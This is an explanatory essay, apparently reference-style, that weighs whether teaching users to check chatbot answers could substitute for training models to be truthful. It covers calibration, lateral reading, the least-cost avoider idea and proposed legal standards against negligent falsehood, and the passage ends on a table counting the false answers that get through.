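# Can user verification skills substitute for truthful AI models?

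## What checking by users and truthfulness in models each mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers, and these are worded as fluently as the true ones. One remedy is for schools, governments and AI companies to teach people to check what they read and give them tools for doing so. The other is for developers to train models to give only true answers and to indicate when they lack the information to answer. Whether user checking could replace truthful models depends on what people do with the answers they get and on how truthful models can become.

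Many people now get answers from AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries who use AI to look for information each week more than doubled in a year, to 24%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has reported 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

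One disputed answer shows where user checking and model truthfulness would each act. James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's allegations that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. He has not yet proved this in court.

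If it happened as he alleges, a system that kept to the contents of the Wikipedia article would not have produced the false claim, and one that found no support for the claim could have left it out. A reader could also have caught the error by opening the article, which attributed no life sentence to Keene. Correcting the model protects everyone who runs the search, but a reader's check protects only that reader, and Keene, who had the most to lose, had no way to make strangers check.

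### Hallucination, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. According to Keene, the answer about him contained two, one about prison and one about Wikipedia. Even if he had been in prison, the claim about Wikipedia would still have been a hallucination, because the article did not support it.

A model is truthful if it avoids making false statements, either by saying what is true or by declining to answer. Its statements are judged against facts outside the model. By this definition, a model that declined every question would be perfectly truthful but useless, so a fair measure of truthfulness has to count the questions a model declines as well as the ones it gets wrong.

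A model is honest when its statements match what it internally represents as true and how uncertain it is. Researchers can only estimate what a model represents, for instance by analysing its network's activity while it answers, so honesty is harder to measure than truthfulness.

An honest model can be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on how people use chatbot answers, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked participants which country has the most forest per inhabitant. The right answer was Suriname while the experiment ran, but the researchers note that Guyana had taken first place by November 29. A model whose training data ended before the change might still represent Suriname as the answer and give it with high confidence, because every source in its data agreed. Its answer would be honest but false. More honesty training would not correct it, though newer data or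 a web search might. A model can also say something true dishonestly, if it endorses a user's opinion to please them while representing that opinion as false, and the opinion turns out to be right.

Calibration concerns confidence. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out right, or, in symbols, when

P(statement is true | stated confidence = p) = p

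for every level of confidence p. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. The other 20 are still false. What the reader gains is a warning about where to look, and that only helps a reader who acts on it. Calibration does not require much knowledge either: a model that answered "50%" to every item in a long true-or-false quiz, half of whose items were true, would be perfectly calibrated and would tell the reader nothing. Nor does honesty guarantee it, because a model can faithfully report an internal confidence that is itself too high.

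### The five steps of verification

Verification is any step a user takes to test an answer against something other than the answer itself. Rereading an answer to see whether it sounds right does not count. A complete check has five steps: suspecting an error, deciding to check, finding an independent source, judging that source, and revising the belief.

Suspicion is difficult because hallucinations rarely look odd. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. For example, when Yazan and colleagues wanted the chatbot to get the forest question wrong, they had it answer French Guiana, which borders Suriname and is also mostly forest. Nothing in the wording gives the error away. A reader who knows that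 French Guiana is part of France, and so not a country, would notice it. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, so they often lack the knowledge to notice such errors. Some people follow a rule instead, such as looking up every medicine dose however plausible it seems, so they check without needing to be suspicious.

The user then has to decide that a claim is worth checking, since nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. According to earlier research summarized by Ibrahim and colleagues, users' decision to rely on a model depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right without it, and what is at stake. Users may also doubt an answer but let it pass because a deadline is near. Even experts can fail to check. Ibrahim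 and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist, an error they would have found by looking up the cases.

A source is independent of an AI answer if its errors have different causes. Such a source is sometimes easy to find. MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI Overview wrongly announced that Anna Mae's Bakery was closing at the end of the month. A customer could have checked by phoning the bakery. Asking the same system again is a much weaker check. Keene alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview was still describing him as serving life without parole, more than a year after the first such statement. A reader who checked the first answer by repeating the search would have seen the same claim and become more confident in it.

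After finding a source, the reader must judge whether to believe it. One technique is lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it. Studying the page itself for signs of quality works badly when anyone can produce a page that looks professional.

The last step is to change one's mind in the right direction. Yazan and colleagues note in their review of earlier studies that people tend to favour search results that confirm what they already believe. A reader can therefore find the correction and still believe the error. A reader can also give up a correct answer because a poor source contradicts it.

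Checking fails if any step fails. Someone with excellent judgement of sources gains nothing from it if they never suspect the answer is wrong. If a reader had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the earlier ones, they would catch about 33% of false answers (0.8⁵). At 95% a step, they would catch 77%. These rates are invented, but they show why a lesson can greatly improve one step and barely change what people end up believing.

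### What training and tools supply

Literacy training aims to improve how people judge information (media literacy) or AI output (AI literacy). A media literacy course might teach lateral reading. Another method, inoculation (also called prebunking), uses teachers, games or short videos to show people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. Much of the evidence on such training involves news headlines and social media posts, and it may not apply to chatbots. Readers can usually look up the outlet behind a headline, but a chatbot's answer may combine many sources or name none.

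Training can also seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious. Suppose a pupil sees ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before a lesson, she believes eight of the true ones and six of the false. Afterwards, she believes six of the true ones and four of the false. Her discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, has not changed, because the gap between the two counts is still two. The lesson has changed only her response bias, a general tendency to believe or doubt items whether or not they are true. If she had instead ended up believing eight of the true headlines and three of the false, her discernment would have improved.

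Researchers often report such gains as an effect size (written d, or SD), the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 58% of untrained people when the effect is 0.2, and higher than about 79% when it is 0.8.

Verification tools include links to sources, search engines, fact-checking sites and a second AI system. They mostly make the third step easier. The user still has to do the suspecting and deciding, and a tool can make the user less suspicious, because a claim that comes with the words "according to Wikipedia" looks as if somebody has already checked it.

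Checking an answer with a second AI system is verification by the user, but its worth depends on the truthfulness of the second model. If the two systems learned from the same faulty pages, their agreement proves little. People do use chatbots for this kind of check. Across 45 markets in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a third of those who get news from chatbots said they ask them to assess the reliability of a news source.

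### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Both are behaviors, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Ibrahim and colleagues stress this difference because a person may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time. They trace the two categories to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied people working with automated machinery and called the two failures misuse and disuse.

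The experiment by Yazan and colleagues can detect both overreliance, which is accepting a false answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. Each of their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. A participant who accepted every chatbot answer would overrely three times, and one who rejected every answer would underrely three times. A study that counted only the false answers people accepted would give the second participant a perfect score, even though they had rejected three correct answers.

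### What it would take to substitute

Training and tools would substitute for truthful models if they left nearly all users with about as few false beliefs as truthful models would. They would have to do this without any improvement in the models and without requiring more time, effort or money than users could spare.

This test is deliberately demanding. It measures what people believe after reading real answers, so a better score at the end of a course is not enough if they still believe most errors in ordinary use. It also counts the correct answers people reject and the hours they spend as drawbacks, since otherwise a public that believed nothing would pass. Success on average does not meet the requirement of "nearly all users", because a programme might turn students into careful checkers and never reach their grandparents, and someone in Keene's position is harmed by the readers who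 did not check, however many others did. The condition about the models is there because, if false beliefs fell while models also became more accurate, the fall would not show that training alone could have been sufficient. A user who checks one chatbot against a newer, more truthful one is likewise relying on more truthful models, which training was supposed to replace.

Literacy training can more easily complement truthful models than substitute for them. Two remedies complement each other when using both leaves fewer false beliefs than using either alone. Training could fall far short of substitution and still be a valuable complement if it helps users catch some of the errors that remain in improved models. But it might disappoint because of automation complacency, the decline in people's monitoring of a machine that is usually right. Every gain in a model's accuracy could make its users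 less vigilant.

Some people think user verification can substitute for truthful models, because no model will be right about everything and a person who knows how to check can do so whatever developers build. Others would make models truthful first, because most readers won't check most answers and a correction at the source reaches all of them. A third group thinks neither can replace the other, so developers should remove as many errors as they can while users save their checking for answers where a mistake would be serious.

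## The case for relying on users' own skills

Most of the researchers and teachers who want people to rely on their own judgement do not think it can substitute for truthful models. The claim that it can is easily confused with the claim that people will need their own judgement however truthful models become.

The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig think skills are indispensable. In *Boosting* (2024), they call better skills a "first line of response" to manipulative products and websites because regulation is slow and companies lobby against it, but they want regulation as well. Sam Wineburg, a Stanford education researcher, takes a similar position. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (2025), he and Ziv advise teachers not to wait for AI companies to fix their models. They also criticise those companies for rewarding chatbots that guess instead of saying "I don't know",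 which would make little sense if skilled students could manage with any model.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, promotes media and information literacy. It also helps journalists respond to misinformation (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025, *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation*). It therefore tries to improve what people read as well as how they read it. None of these advocates argues that skills are enough. AI companies come closest to that position when they tell users to check every answer.

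### Boosting people's competences

Herzog and Hertwig call their approach boosting, which means giving people a competence and letting them decide whether to use it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's *Nudging and Boosting* (2017) contrasts it with nudging, in which a designer arranges people's options so that most will choose a particular one, for instance by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. A nudge depends on the designer's good intentions and usually stops working when the designer removes it, whereas people are meant to keep the competence they gain from a boost.

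One of Herzog and Hertwig's examples is a medical calculation. Of the patients who walk into a clinic, 10% have sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of those without it. How likely is a patient with the symptoms to have sepsis? It is tempting to answer 80%. Someone with the right training pictures 100 patients instead. Ten have sepsis, and eight of them show the symptoms. Ninety do not have it, and nine of them show the symptoms anyway. So

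P(sepsis | symptoms) = 8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47%.

In an experiment that Herzog and Hertwig cite, people learned this conversion in under two hours and could still do it three months later. They no longer needed a well-meaning hospital to present the numbers clearly, but they still needed the numbers to be true. If a chatbot had invented the 80%, a trained person would have done the calculation correctly and still got the wrong answer.

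Other boosts deal with the information itself. Herzog and Hertwig describe work by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues on "critical ignoring", or deciding what does not deserve attention. In an experiment by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, filling in a short questionnaire about their own extraversion made people better at recognising advertisements aimed at their personality type. Media literacy teaching in general has a mixed record. In *Fostering Media Literacy*, d'Haenens, Vissenberg and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of the 678 effects measured in 119 studies were not statistically significant.

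### Lateral reading on a website

Lateral reading is a boost that researchers found by watching experts. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site almost at once to find out who was behind it. The historians and students stayed on the page and often fell for official-looking logos and domain names.

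Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues (2018), in *Phi Delta Kappan*, apply the method to a real site, minimumwage.com. A student wants to know whether raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour is sound policy, and a search leads her to the site. It looks scholarly, and its "About" page attributes it to the Employment Policies Institute, "a non-profit research organization". She should then open a new tab, search for the institute by name, and read through the results before clicking on the most useful ones. The results include a *Salon* article about a PR firm posing as a think tank and a *New York Times* article on the institute's industry ties. From these she learns that the institute is a front for a public relations firm working for the food and beverage industry, which opposes a higher minimum wage. She goes back to the site, or looks for a better one, only after learning this.

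She has learned through lateral reading who is behind the site and what they want, but she has not yet shown that anything on it is false. She would need other coverage to test a particular figure. Few students get even this far without help. When Breakstone and colleagues asked 197 undergraduates whether the site was reliable and let them search anywhere, only 5% identified the firm behind it. Some trusted the institute because its address ended in .org, which is a sign of quality on many school checklists.

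Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to evaluate online information, built lateral reading into a routine called SIFT. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019), he advises readers to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims and quotations back to their original context.

### Checking a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer often has no author or institute to look up. A reader can search for "ChatGPT" and learn that it makes mistakes, but not whether a particular sentence is wrong. In a pilot study by Wineburg's group, students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and some praised it for being detailed.

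The reader therefore has to start from the claim. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) use the example of the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. A chatbot told one of them that an unknown British soldier had started the fighting and that two or three British soldiers had died. In fact nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Neither error "sounds fishy" to someone who is still learning the subject, so Wineburg and Ziv advise students to leave the chatbot and search the wider web, including Wikipedia, where claims should come with references. A student who did this would pick out the two claims, search for each, and open the references. She would then correct the number of deaths and accept that nobody knows who fired the first shot.

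Checking a chatbot's answer takes more work than checking a website. With a single search about the Employment Policies Institute, the student can learn how warily to read everything on minimumwage.com. But a chatbot's correct sentence about the date of the battle is little evidence that its next sentence is correct, so an answer with ten important claims may need ten searches. If the chatbot gives links, the student can start there, but she still has to open each page, see whether it supports the claim, and find out who published it.

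For about two years Caulfield told teachers that SIFT needed no change for AI. In *SIFT for AI*, he recalls giving up that position after a talk in October 2024. His new draft begins in the chatbot, where the user pastes in the claim, asks for the evidence on it, and requests better sources. Only the last move, "Track it down", takes the user to the cited pages. Caulfield says in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* that he has not had the resources to test the draft.

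Until then the user is relying on the model. In more than a thousand trials with Google's AI Mode, scored by Caulfield's own automatic grader, almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answers. Asking one is a useful habit to teach, but the improvement comes from what the model does with the question. The model can also confirm something false. In an interview, *Digital literacy in the AI era (Part 1)* (Peterkin, 2025), Wineburg describes asking a chatbot to verify a supposed quotation about Japan being ready to surrender before the atomic bombs fell. It confirmed the wording and said the quotation was in Japanese communications. Wineburg had written about the subject and knew this was false, but a student would probably have thought the check had succeeded.

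### A skill that works on any source

Developers can make their own models more truthful, but they cannot fix a rival's model or stop people from lying. They also cannot control what happens to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and retrain it to promote a product or a political party. A reader who looks for a second source can use the same habit against all of these. Herzog and Hertwig similarly point out that a public authority can rearrange a canteen to encourage healthier eating, but that people eat most ultra-processed food at home or in shops and restaurants, where no well-meaning designer can help them.

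This is the best argument that users need verification skills, but it doesn't show that those skills are enough, because the second source has to be truthful. The student looking at minimumwage.com depended on journalists who had already investigated the institute. Lateral reading works by finding people who got it right, so it gets harder as their work becomes scarcer or more expensive to read.

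Caulfield thinks this is already happening. Newspapers have put up paywalls, and social media platforms show posts with outside links to fewer people. His team studied three days of Twitter posts about the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. Posts from the six most-followed news organisations drew 112 million views, while those from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, most of them sharing unsourced information, drew 1.6 billion. Investigating such accounts turns up little, which is one reason he now tells students to start with the claim. Deceivers can adapt too. Front groups already have the .org addresses and polished "About" pages that count in a site's favour on checklists, and a determined group could publish several supporting sites for lateral readers to find.

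### Matching effort to the stakes

Readers also know why they are asking, which a model would have to guess. One person may read a sentence about a drug's side effects out of curiosity, while another may use it to decide whether to take the drug. Caulfield wants students to get quick at simple checks partly so that they have more time for the questions that matter to them. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he describes seeing a post that accused the bowling company Bowlero of ruining league play and asking AI Mode for the evidence on both sides. Its answer included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over 36 weeks. Many of the citations were to the discussion site Reddit. He was only curious, so he stopped there, but he would have traced the $60,000 figure if more had depended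 on it.

But how much effort a check deserves also depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. If a check always catches an error, it is worth making when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from believing a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake would cost the user $200 and checking takes $5 worth of time. Checking pays if more than one such answer in 40 is wrong. The user may know L and c better than anybody, but p depends on the model. A calibrated model could state it, in which case the user would be matching effort to stakes with the model's help.

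The rule also leaves out losses to other people, such as the harm to James Keene if strangers believe he is in prison.

### Contested questions

Some questions have no agreed answer for a company to train into its model. One of Wineburg's examples is whether the United States had to drop the atomic bomb to end the Second World War, which involves moral values as well as historical evidence. If a few companies trained their models to take one side, millions of people would hear the same opinion presented as fact. Caulfield advises people searching the web to find out what most experts think, but leaves them free to disagree if they have reason to.

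However, a truthful model can say that historians disagree and explain why, without taking a side. Wineburg and Ziv note that chatbots often do this when asked for the evidence for and against a claim. Contested questions also involve many undisputed facts. People who disagree about the bomb can still agree on whether a quotation appears in a document. Deciding which questions are open is harder. A company that treats a settled question as open, or an open one as settled, misleads all its users at once, and they will find out only if some of them check other sources. This is a good reason to preserve people's ability to check, but it does not justify tolerating invented quotations.

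### Judging for oneself

The last argument would apply even if models never made mistakes. Herzog and Hertwig borrow it from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that free people must be able to subject their choices, including their goals and values, to "reasoned scrutiny". A boost needs the person's cooperation, which they can refuse, whereas a nudge can work on someone who never notices it. Wineburg adds that people get better at thinking by doing it. He compares a student who has ChatGPT write an essay to someone at the gym who drinks a smoothie while a machine lifts the weights.

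This argument strongly supports teaching people to judge, but it gives little reason not to make models truthful. A patient may carefully weigh an operation against what she wants from life, but if a chatbot invented the survival rate, she is not making the choice she thinks she is. Because no one can scrutinise everything, people also use judgement to decide whom to trust on a subject, and relying on that trusted party turns out better when it tells the truth.

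### When companies tell users to check

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, writes in its consumer terms that users "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". It warns that outputs may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". The warning is sound, since detail is what impressed the students in Wineburg's pilot study. Anthropic also describes the technology as still improving, so it does not claim that users' checks make better models unnecessary. But in practice its rule makes users responsible for catching every remaining error, regardless of how a court would treat it.

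Few people could follow the rule literally. Caulfield, who has spent years making checks quicker, tells people they can stop early when little is at stake. A user who confirmed every statement would also lose much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. The rule suits answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the name of a half-remembered film, much better than it suits long medical explanations.

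Herzog and Hertwig worry about this use of their ideas. They repeat the charge that fossil fuel lobbyists promoted the personal carbon footprint to draw attention away from regulating the industry's emissions, and note that credit card companies pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools. An AI company could similarly pay for literacy courses and then blame users for the errors they miss. The courses might still be worth taking, but they would not excuse the company from fixing errors that it could remove more easily than its users could find them.

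## The case for making models truthful first

When a company tells users to check every answer, it shifts the work of catching errors from one developer to millions of users. Advocates of making models truthful first want the developer to do most of that work. They think the developer can do it more efficiently, and that users will miss many errors however well they are taught. This position is compatible with teaching people to check answers, but not with using that teaching as a reason to delay fixing the models.

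### The least-cost avoider

Lawyers and economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for whoever could prevent a harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea around 1970 in his work on accidents. If the law makes the least-cost avoider pay for the harm, that party has a reason to take precautions, and nobody else has to take more expensive ones. Suppose some glass bottles burst because of tiny cracks. Thousands of customers could inspect their own bottles, but the bottler can inspect them all on the production line with better equipment, so the bottler is the least-cost avoider.

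Suppose 50,000 people each get 20 answers from a chatbot, and one of the 20 is the same false answer for everyone. Checking an answer takes $1 worth of time and catches an error 80% of the time. Since readers don't know which answer is false, they have to check all 20. Together they spend $1 million worth of time, and 10,000 of them still believe the false answer. If the developer could correct it for less than $1 million, that would cost less overall than having readers check, and it would protect all 50,000. These figures are invented, but checking does become less efficient as models improve, because if only one answer in 200 were false, each reader would have to check 200 answers to have the same chance of catching it.

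*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems. If a developer corrected a model to meet such a standard, the correction would reach everyone who uses the model, including people who would never take a course in checking AI answers. By contrast, a one-hour lesson for each of the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reports would take 1.2 billion hours of their time, plus the teachers' time.

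A developer can't foresee every question, and a mistake that only one person will ever see may be easier for that person to catch than for the developer to prevent. The lawyers who filed six invented citations could have looked them up in minutes. But a developer rarely corrects answers one at a time. Training a model to stop inventing court cases prevents that error for every lawyer who uses it, so the effort of training should be compared with the effort of all the checks it makes unnecessary.

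### Errors that readers have no reason to suspect

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors that only an expert would notice, which they call "careless speech". A model could produce careless speech without making a false statement, by leaving out vital context, presenting one school of thought as the only one, or giving no sign of uncertainty where the evidence is thin.

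In one of their examples, ChatGPT listed a person's explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing their data under EU law. Consent is only one of several possible bases. A data protection lawyer would spot the mistake, but a small shop owner who wanted to know whether she could keep a customer list would have no reason to doubt it. Developers have since replaced that model, but however often models make such errors, she can't tell which answers need checking, so she must either check them all or take some on trust.

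Checking every answer from a chatbot uses up much of the time a user hoped to save. If she could research a question herself in 20 minutes, and asking the chatbot takes one minute, she saves 19 minutes. If she then spends 15 minutes checking the answer, she saves only four. Companies' checking tools do not always remove this work. Wachter and colleagues quote a Google help page from May 2024 that recommended a button for double-checking answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini. The page warned that the button could find content that seemed to match Gemini's statement but contradicted it, so users should read and evaluate that content too.

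Checking a model's answers is also harder for some users than for others. As Wachter and colleagues point out, generating text with a model is quick and cheap, but finding the errors in it takes independent expertise, time and willingness. A pharmacist who reads a wrong dose may recognise it at once. Someone caring for a sick parent, with no medical training and a week to wait for an appointment, may act on it. The carer has more reason than the pharmacist to ask the chatbot, and more to lose if it is wrong. Truthful models would help such people most, provided that developers did not achieve truthfulness by making models decline most medical questions, because a carer with nobody else to ask needs an answer.

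### Knowing better and believing anyway

Users who know that chatbots make things up may still not act on that knowledge. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026), an essay from a Dutch centre for the ethics of technology, begins with a story about ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew it was only a program, but after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room.

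The essayist concludes that AI literacy "aims at the wrong target" because people often know what a chatbot is but still want something from it, such as company or understanding. The essay concerns harmful attachment to chatbots, so it bears only indirectly on false answers. Its argument applies best to questions where the user hopes for a particular answer. Someone who wants to hear that a lump is harmless may know that chatbots err and still stop at the first reassuring reply. The argument applies less well to a question like which country has the most forest per inhabitant, since hardly anyone cares whether the answer is Suriname or Guyana.

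Truthful models would not solve the essayist's problem either, because ELIZA did not win the secretary's confidence by getting facts wrong. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) describe AI literacy, as schools and companies now teach it, as a symptom of the confusion it is supposed to cure. But they want to replace it with a more critical kind of literacy, which they call "the only sensible way forward".

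### When individual remedies displace other ones

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent much of their careers designing ways to help individuals make better choices. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they call this focus a mistake. In the "i-frame", a social problem comes from individuals' weaknesses and the remedy is to help them behave better, whereas in the "s-frame" it comes from the system of rules and institutions people live under and the remedy is to change that system.

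They describe the same pattern in climate change, obesity and retirement saving. Companies present a problem as a matter of personal responsibility, and behavioural scientists try to help individuals cope with it. Policymakers hope that this will be a cheap alternative to regulation or taxes. The results are disappointing, and meanwhile the companies keep lobbying over the rules. In the United States, for example, many employers replaced pensions that paid a predictable income with accounts in which workers had to save for themselves. Researchers then tested ways to teach and encourage workers to save more. Australia instead required employers and employees to contribute, and went from having lower retirement savings than the United States to being one of the countries best prepared for retirement.

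Two kinds of evidence support the critique. The first is that individual measures often achieve little. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two US "nudge units". The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. But nudges change how choices are presented without teaching people anything, so these results are weak evidence about whether lessons in checking sources work.

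The second is that individual measures can weaken support for larger ones. In experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned that a government could nudge households towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. When the researchers also told them how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose. A meta-analysis of environmental behaviour found that individual action slightly reduced people's support for policies, though other results were mixed.

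These studies concern energy and the environment, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. If the effect carries over, a government that pays for AI literacy courses might feel less pressure to regulate false answers, and voters might think the problem was being dealt with. That is plausible, and the closest precedent is financial education. Chater and Loewenstein quote the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that financial-literacy education puts the blame on consumers for their troubles while "deflecting calls for effective market regulation". Yet the carbon tax experiments also suggest that being frank about how much the courses can do could avoid the effect. Chater and Loewenstein accept that individual and systemic measures can work together, as warning labels and taxes do against smoking, and that some systemic policies fail or backfire.

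### A standard against negligent falsehood

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues set out a detailed systemic approach in which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a system of the time should have been able to recognise this. An investigator could show negligence using only the statement and an account of what a competent system could have worked out, whereas showing that a model lied would require knowing what it internally represented as true.

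On the Suriname question, a model trained before Guyana took first place, with no access to newer data, would be wrong to answer "Suriname" but not negligent. If it could search the web and had an up-to-date ranking available, the same answer might be negligent. The standard can therefore rise as technology improves, and developers can't excuse an avoidable error by saying that older models made it too.

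Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Adjudication matters because no test before release can cover everything millions of people will ask. Someone in James Keene's position could take the disputed statement to an adjudicator, who would compare it with the Wikipedia article.

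### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty to be truthful in EU law as it stood in 2024 and found little. Some such duties bind scientists, schools, archives and certain professions, but they seldom apply to private companies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, which doesn't help them judge whether its answers are true. Rules on defective products compensate people for losses such as injury or damaged property, but a subtly wrong account of history causes neither. Its harm builds up as people repeat it, publish it online and train later models on it, so no single reader can show much damage. Readers who check the account protect themselves but don't stop it from spreading.

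The most promising precedent Wachter and colleagues found was a German ruling against Google over autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman's name with fraud. The court accepted that users expect such suggestions to reflect something real, and the researchers take this to be true even of users who know the suggestions come from other people's searches. Like the ELIZA story, this suggests that knowing how a system works does not stop people believing its output. But the ruling required Google to act only after a complaint, and it concerned a damaged reputation, which most careless speech does not involve.

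They therefore propose a new legal duty for companies to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a wide range of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in decisions on contentious topics. The duty is meant to change companies' incentives. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the paper, Wachter says these currently favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

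Wachter and colleagues chose the word "minimise" because they think language models cannot avoid careless speech altogether. The word also makes the duty hard to enforce. A court could tell whether a company had published a report, but it would struggle to decide whether an answer drew on enough schools of thought. The test of negligent falsehood is narrower and would be easier to apply, but it would miss the one-sided and incomplete answers that most concern Wachter and colleagues.

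### Who decides what is true

Whoever applies a standard of truthfulness may be mistaken or corrupt. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions they propose and use them for censorship and propaganda. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session with them, one participant asked whether the proposal might inspire politicians and chief executives to put more pressure on AI systems to assert falsehoods. The reply was that governments and technology platforms might not leave AI speech alone otherwise. If they are going to regulate it anyway, a public standard with a stated test may be safer than rules a government makes up as it goes along. This answer is reasonable where courts and the press are independent, but much less reassuring where a government controls the people who apply the standard.

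A central standard can also do harm unintentionally. If a certifier's reference list still ranked Suriname first, it might push every certified model towards the same outdated answer. Comparing certified models would then not reveal the error.

Proponents have two replies. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single body, public or private, should be the arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how a model arrives at and supports its claims, and does not require it to match an official list of facts. The other reply, from an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, is that standards could be voluntary and users could choose among competing evaluators. A commenter there had objected that this could split the internet into camps, each with an evaluator that confirmed what its members already believed. Competition makes it harder for one body to mislead everybody, but it does not prevent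 that. The danger is smallest for errors that people of any politics can recognise, such as an invented quotation or a link to a page that does not support the claim. A standard limited to these errors would miss many false answers, but it would not need a central authority to decide what is true.

### Makers who will not cooperate

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard, and a legal duty applies only in the country that enacts it. The duty proposed by Wachter and colleagues partly addresses this because it would cover commercial products built on a model as well as the model itself. If a company turned an uncertified open-weight model into a health chatbot for European patients, it would have to answer for what the chatbot told them, whoever had trained the model.

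Certification could help with the rest by showing who has cooperated. Users could look for a certificate to learn whether anybody had examined an unfamiliar chatbot, instead of testing its answers one by one, and search engines or app stores could refuse to carry uncertified systems. Users would still have to notice the certificate and care about it, and a fraudster could forge one. Neither remedy would stop someone who runs a modified model on a private computer to write lies and posts them under a human name. Readers would need checking skills that work on any source to catch those lies, though a truthful model would give them a better place to check.

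## The case for combining the two

People who favor combining the two approaches want developers to make models give fewer false answers and to design those answers so that users can easily check them. Ibrahim and colleagues, who take this view, support teaching people about AI but warn that this has "diminishing returns" if the systems themselves encourage overreliance. They also don't expect better models to make checking unnecessary, because a model's remaining errors become harder to notice as its answers become more convincing.

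Some simple arithmetic shows when better models and more checking do the same job, and when one makes the other more useful.

### Counting the false answers that get through

Suppose users receive N answers, of which a share e are false. They check a share v of all the answers, and each check of a false answer has a probability d of exposing it. Then

false answers accepted = N × e × (1 − v × d).

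Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 10% are false. Users check 40% of the answers, and a check exposes a false one 75% of the time. Of the 100 false answers, users check 40 and catch 30, so they accept 70. The table shows how the number of false answers accepted changes with a better model, more checking, or a model that flags its doubtful answers.

| Situation | Answers checked | False answers accepted |
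|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 70 |
| Error rate falls to 5% | 400 | 35 |
| Error rate stays at 10%, users check more | about 870 | 35 |
| Error rate stays at 10%, users check everything | 1,000 | 25 |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 400 | 7 |
| Error rate stays at 10%, users check only flagged answers | 200 | 40 |

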